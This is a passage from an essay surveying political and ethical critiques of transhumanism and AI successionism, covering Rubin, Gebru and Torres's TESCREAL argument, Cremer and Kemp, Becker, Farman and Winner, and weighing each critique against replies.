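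### Rubin on transhumanism and extinction

Political critics look at where such ideas come from and whom they serve. In *Eclipse of Man* (2014), the political scientist Charles Rubin argues that the transhumanist idea of progress leads to human extinction rather than merely risking it. He traces the idea from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the 1790s hoped human life could be extended indefinitely, through twentieth-century scientists to Moravec and Kurzweil. Over that period, hopes of relieving human misery turned into plans to leave humanity behind.

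Rubin cites J. D. Bernal, a British physicist who imagined in 1929 that altered humans would move into space while the rest stayed on Earth. The planet might become "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never noticed. Rubin also finds a contradiction in calling this progress, because if posthumans will be beyond our understanding, we have no standard by which to judge them better than ourselves.

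Rubin's evidence shows that several influential writers accepted the end of humanity, but not that everyone who wants longer lives or better memories must accept it, since people can stop at those improvements. Rubin can answer that competition would push them further, and Altman's argument for merging with machines gives that answer some support.

### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, made a broader accusation with Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they connect transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an optimistic transhumanist movement of the 1990s. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money, and longtermists give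 great weight to the distant future.

Gebru and Torres think this family of ideas drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can. They add that nobody can properly test such a machine for safety because it has no defined purpose. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular introduction to their argument, begins with the fact that companies don't agree on what AGI is.

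Part of their evidence is that the same people and funders recur across the movements. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. They also trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he thought these pressures would act too slowly to matter.

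Critics call this guilt by association. Huxley's opinions can't show that a brain implant is wrong, and present-day transhumanists seldom discuss him. Most also reject state control over reproduction, which did the worst damage in the history of eugenics. But Gebru and Torres's evidence is harder to dismiss where it concerns intelligence. Ranking people or species by intelligence was central to eugenics, and some successionists still treat it as the measure of who should inherit the world.

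The charge of lumping opponents together is harder to answer. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the acronym doesn't account for left-wing transhumanists, who want public healthcare to provide enhancement. It also groups Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty against superintelligence, with the people who hope to build it. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, replies that TESCREAL is just a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview. The label may describe a background shared by both sides of the main dispute about AI, but it can't explain why they disagree.

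Torres usefully distinguishes AI successionists, who want separate machines to displace humanity, from those who want the posthumans to be transformed versions of people. The two groups often oppose each other, but Torres calls both pro-extinctionist. Torres includes Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the examples because Amodei has written that uploads might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say the species should die out.

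Torres argues that posthumans would see unaltered people as useless and in the way, so anyone who wants posthumans is in effect choosing extinction. This argument confuses what a person wants with what might follow from it. Someone who flies on holiday contributes to global warming without being in favour of it. Torres's prediction about posthumans is also close to the trilemma's second premise, that unaltered humans can't keep their place beside superior minds. A critic of transhumanism needs as much evidence for that prediction as Vinge does.

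Journalists sometimes make a similar leap. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, describes people who are "actually pretty okay with" humanity being replaced or wiped out. That attitude is alarming, but it falls short of the secret hope described in the headline.

### Transhumanist assumptions in research on risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk themselves, made a narrower criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's founding texts took a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Their main evidence is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe. Researchers who adopted this definition also adopted a view about what humanity is for that most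 people have never been asked about.

Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the loss of a utopia, and to involve a much wider public in deciding which risks are worth taking. Cremer also reported that senior scholars had privately warned the two of them that criticizing leading figures might cost them their funding. That would be a serious problem in any small field with a few rich donors, though outsiders can't easily assess private warnings.

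Defenders can reply that nobody has to be a transhumanist to oppose the death of eight billion people. They are right, since violent extinction is wrong on every view in Torres's map. This supports Cremer and Kemp's proposal, because research on preventing extinction could continue without the disputed assumptions. The assumptions matter when the choice is between a risky technology and a permanent halt, because only some people regard the halt as a catastrophe.

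### Who profits, who counts and who decides

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that visions of superintelligence and space empires suit the billionaires who promote them, because they reduce every problem to a technical one, promise endless growth, and excuse present harm with future glory. He also disputes Musk's presentation of Mars as a refuge for humanity, pointing out that even just after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, Earth was more habitable than Mars, which has toxic soil, almost no air and little protection from radiation. Growth cannot be endless either, because energy use rising by 3% a year would exceed the sun's entire output in about a thousand years.

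Limits a thousand years away do not affect whether people could lose control of AI in the next twenty. Self-interest also explains some believers better than others, and it fits Yudkowsky poorly because he wants to ban a very profitable product. The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a more personal explanation, that people who build AI while fearing it could end humanity can relieve this conflict by deciding that replacement would be good. This is plausible, but similar reasoning could explain almost any belief, including a critic's.

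Farman is more interested in whose humanity the future is supposed to preserve. The immortalists he studied were mostly white, well-off Americans, and they tended to think of a person as information that a machine could store. Many people would say that their families, their land or their ancestors also make them who they are, and an upload would leave these out. Farman connects this with a longer history in which Europeans spoke for "humanity" while treating colonised people as less than fully human. Ali goes further and interprets talk of existential risk as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when others challenge it.

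Farman's observation is useful because uploading requires someone to choose what to copy, and a narrow group could easily leave out what others value most. Transhumanists can answer that a wider group could make the choice, and that people everywhere have wanted to avoid death. Ali's claim is much harder to test. People of many backgrounds fear losing control of AI, as do governments that have no interest in white dominance.

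The political theorist Langdon Winner asked who makes these decisions. In *Are Humans Obsolete?* (2002), he complained that enthusiasts for a posthuman future present it as the next step in evolution, when it is a set of projects chosen by particular scientists and companies. The enthusiasts write that "we" will redesign ourselves, but most of those included in that "we" have had no say. Winner drew his evidence from the enthusiasts' own books, and later events also support his complaint. In an interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun points out that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs strongly influence decisions that affect everyone.

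In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none at all, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll should be treated with some caution, but the gap is very large.

Successionists can reply that majorities have often been wrong about who deserves moral concern, and that one country's vote can't bind another's companies. Both points are true, but neither gives a few companies the right to choose for everyone. Musk justified continuing despite the risk by saying that nobody can stop AI, and Sutton says much the same about succession. Winner's objection applies to both claims, because the people making them are building AI themselves and could decide to wait, as the companies that paused in 2026 did.
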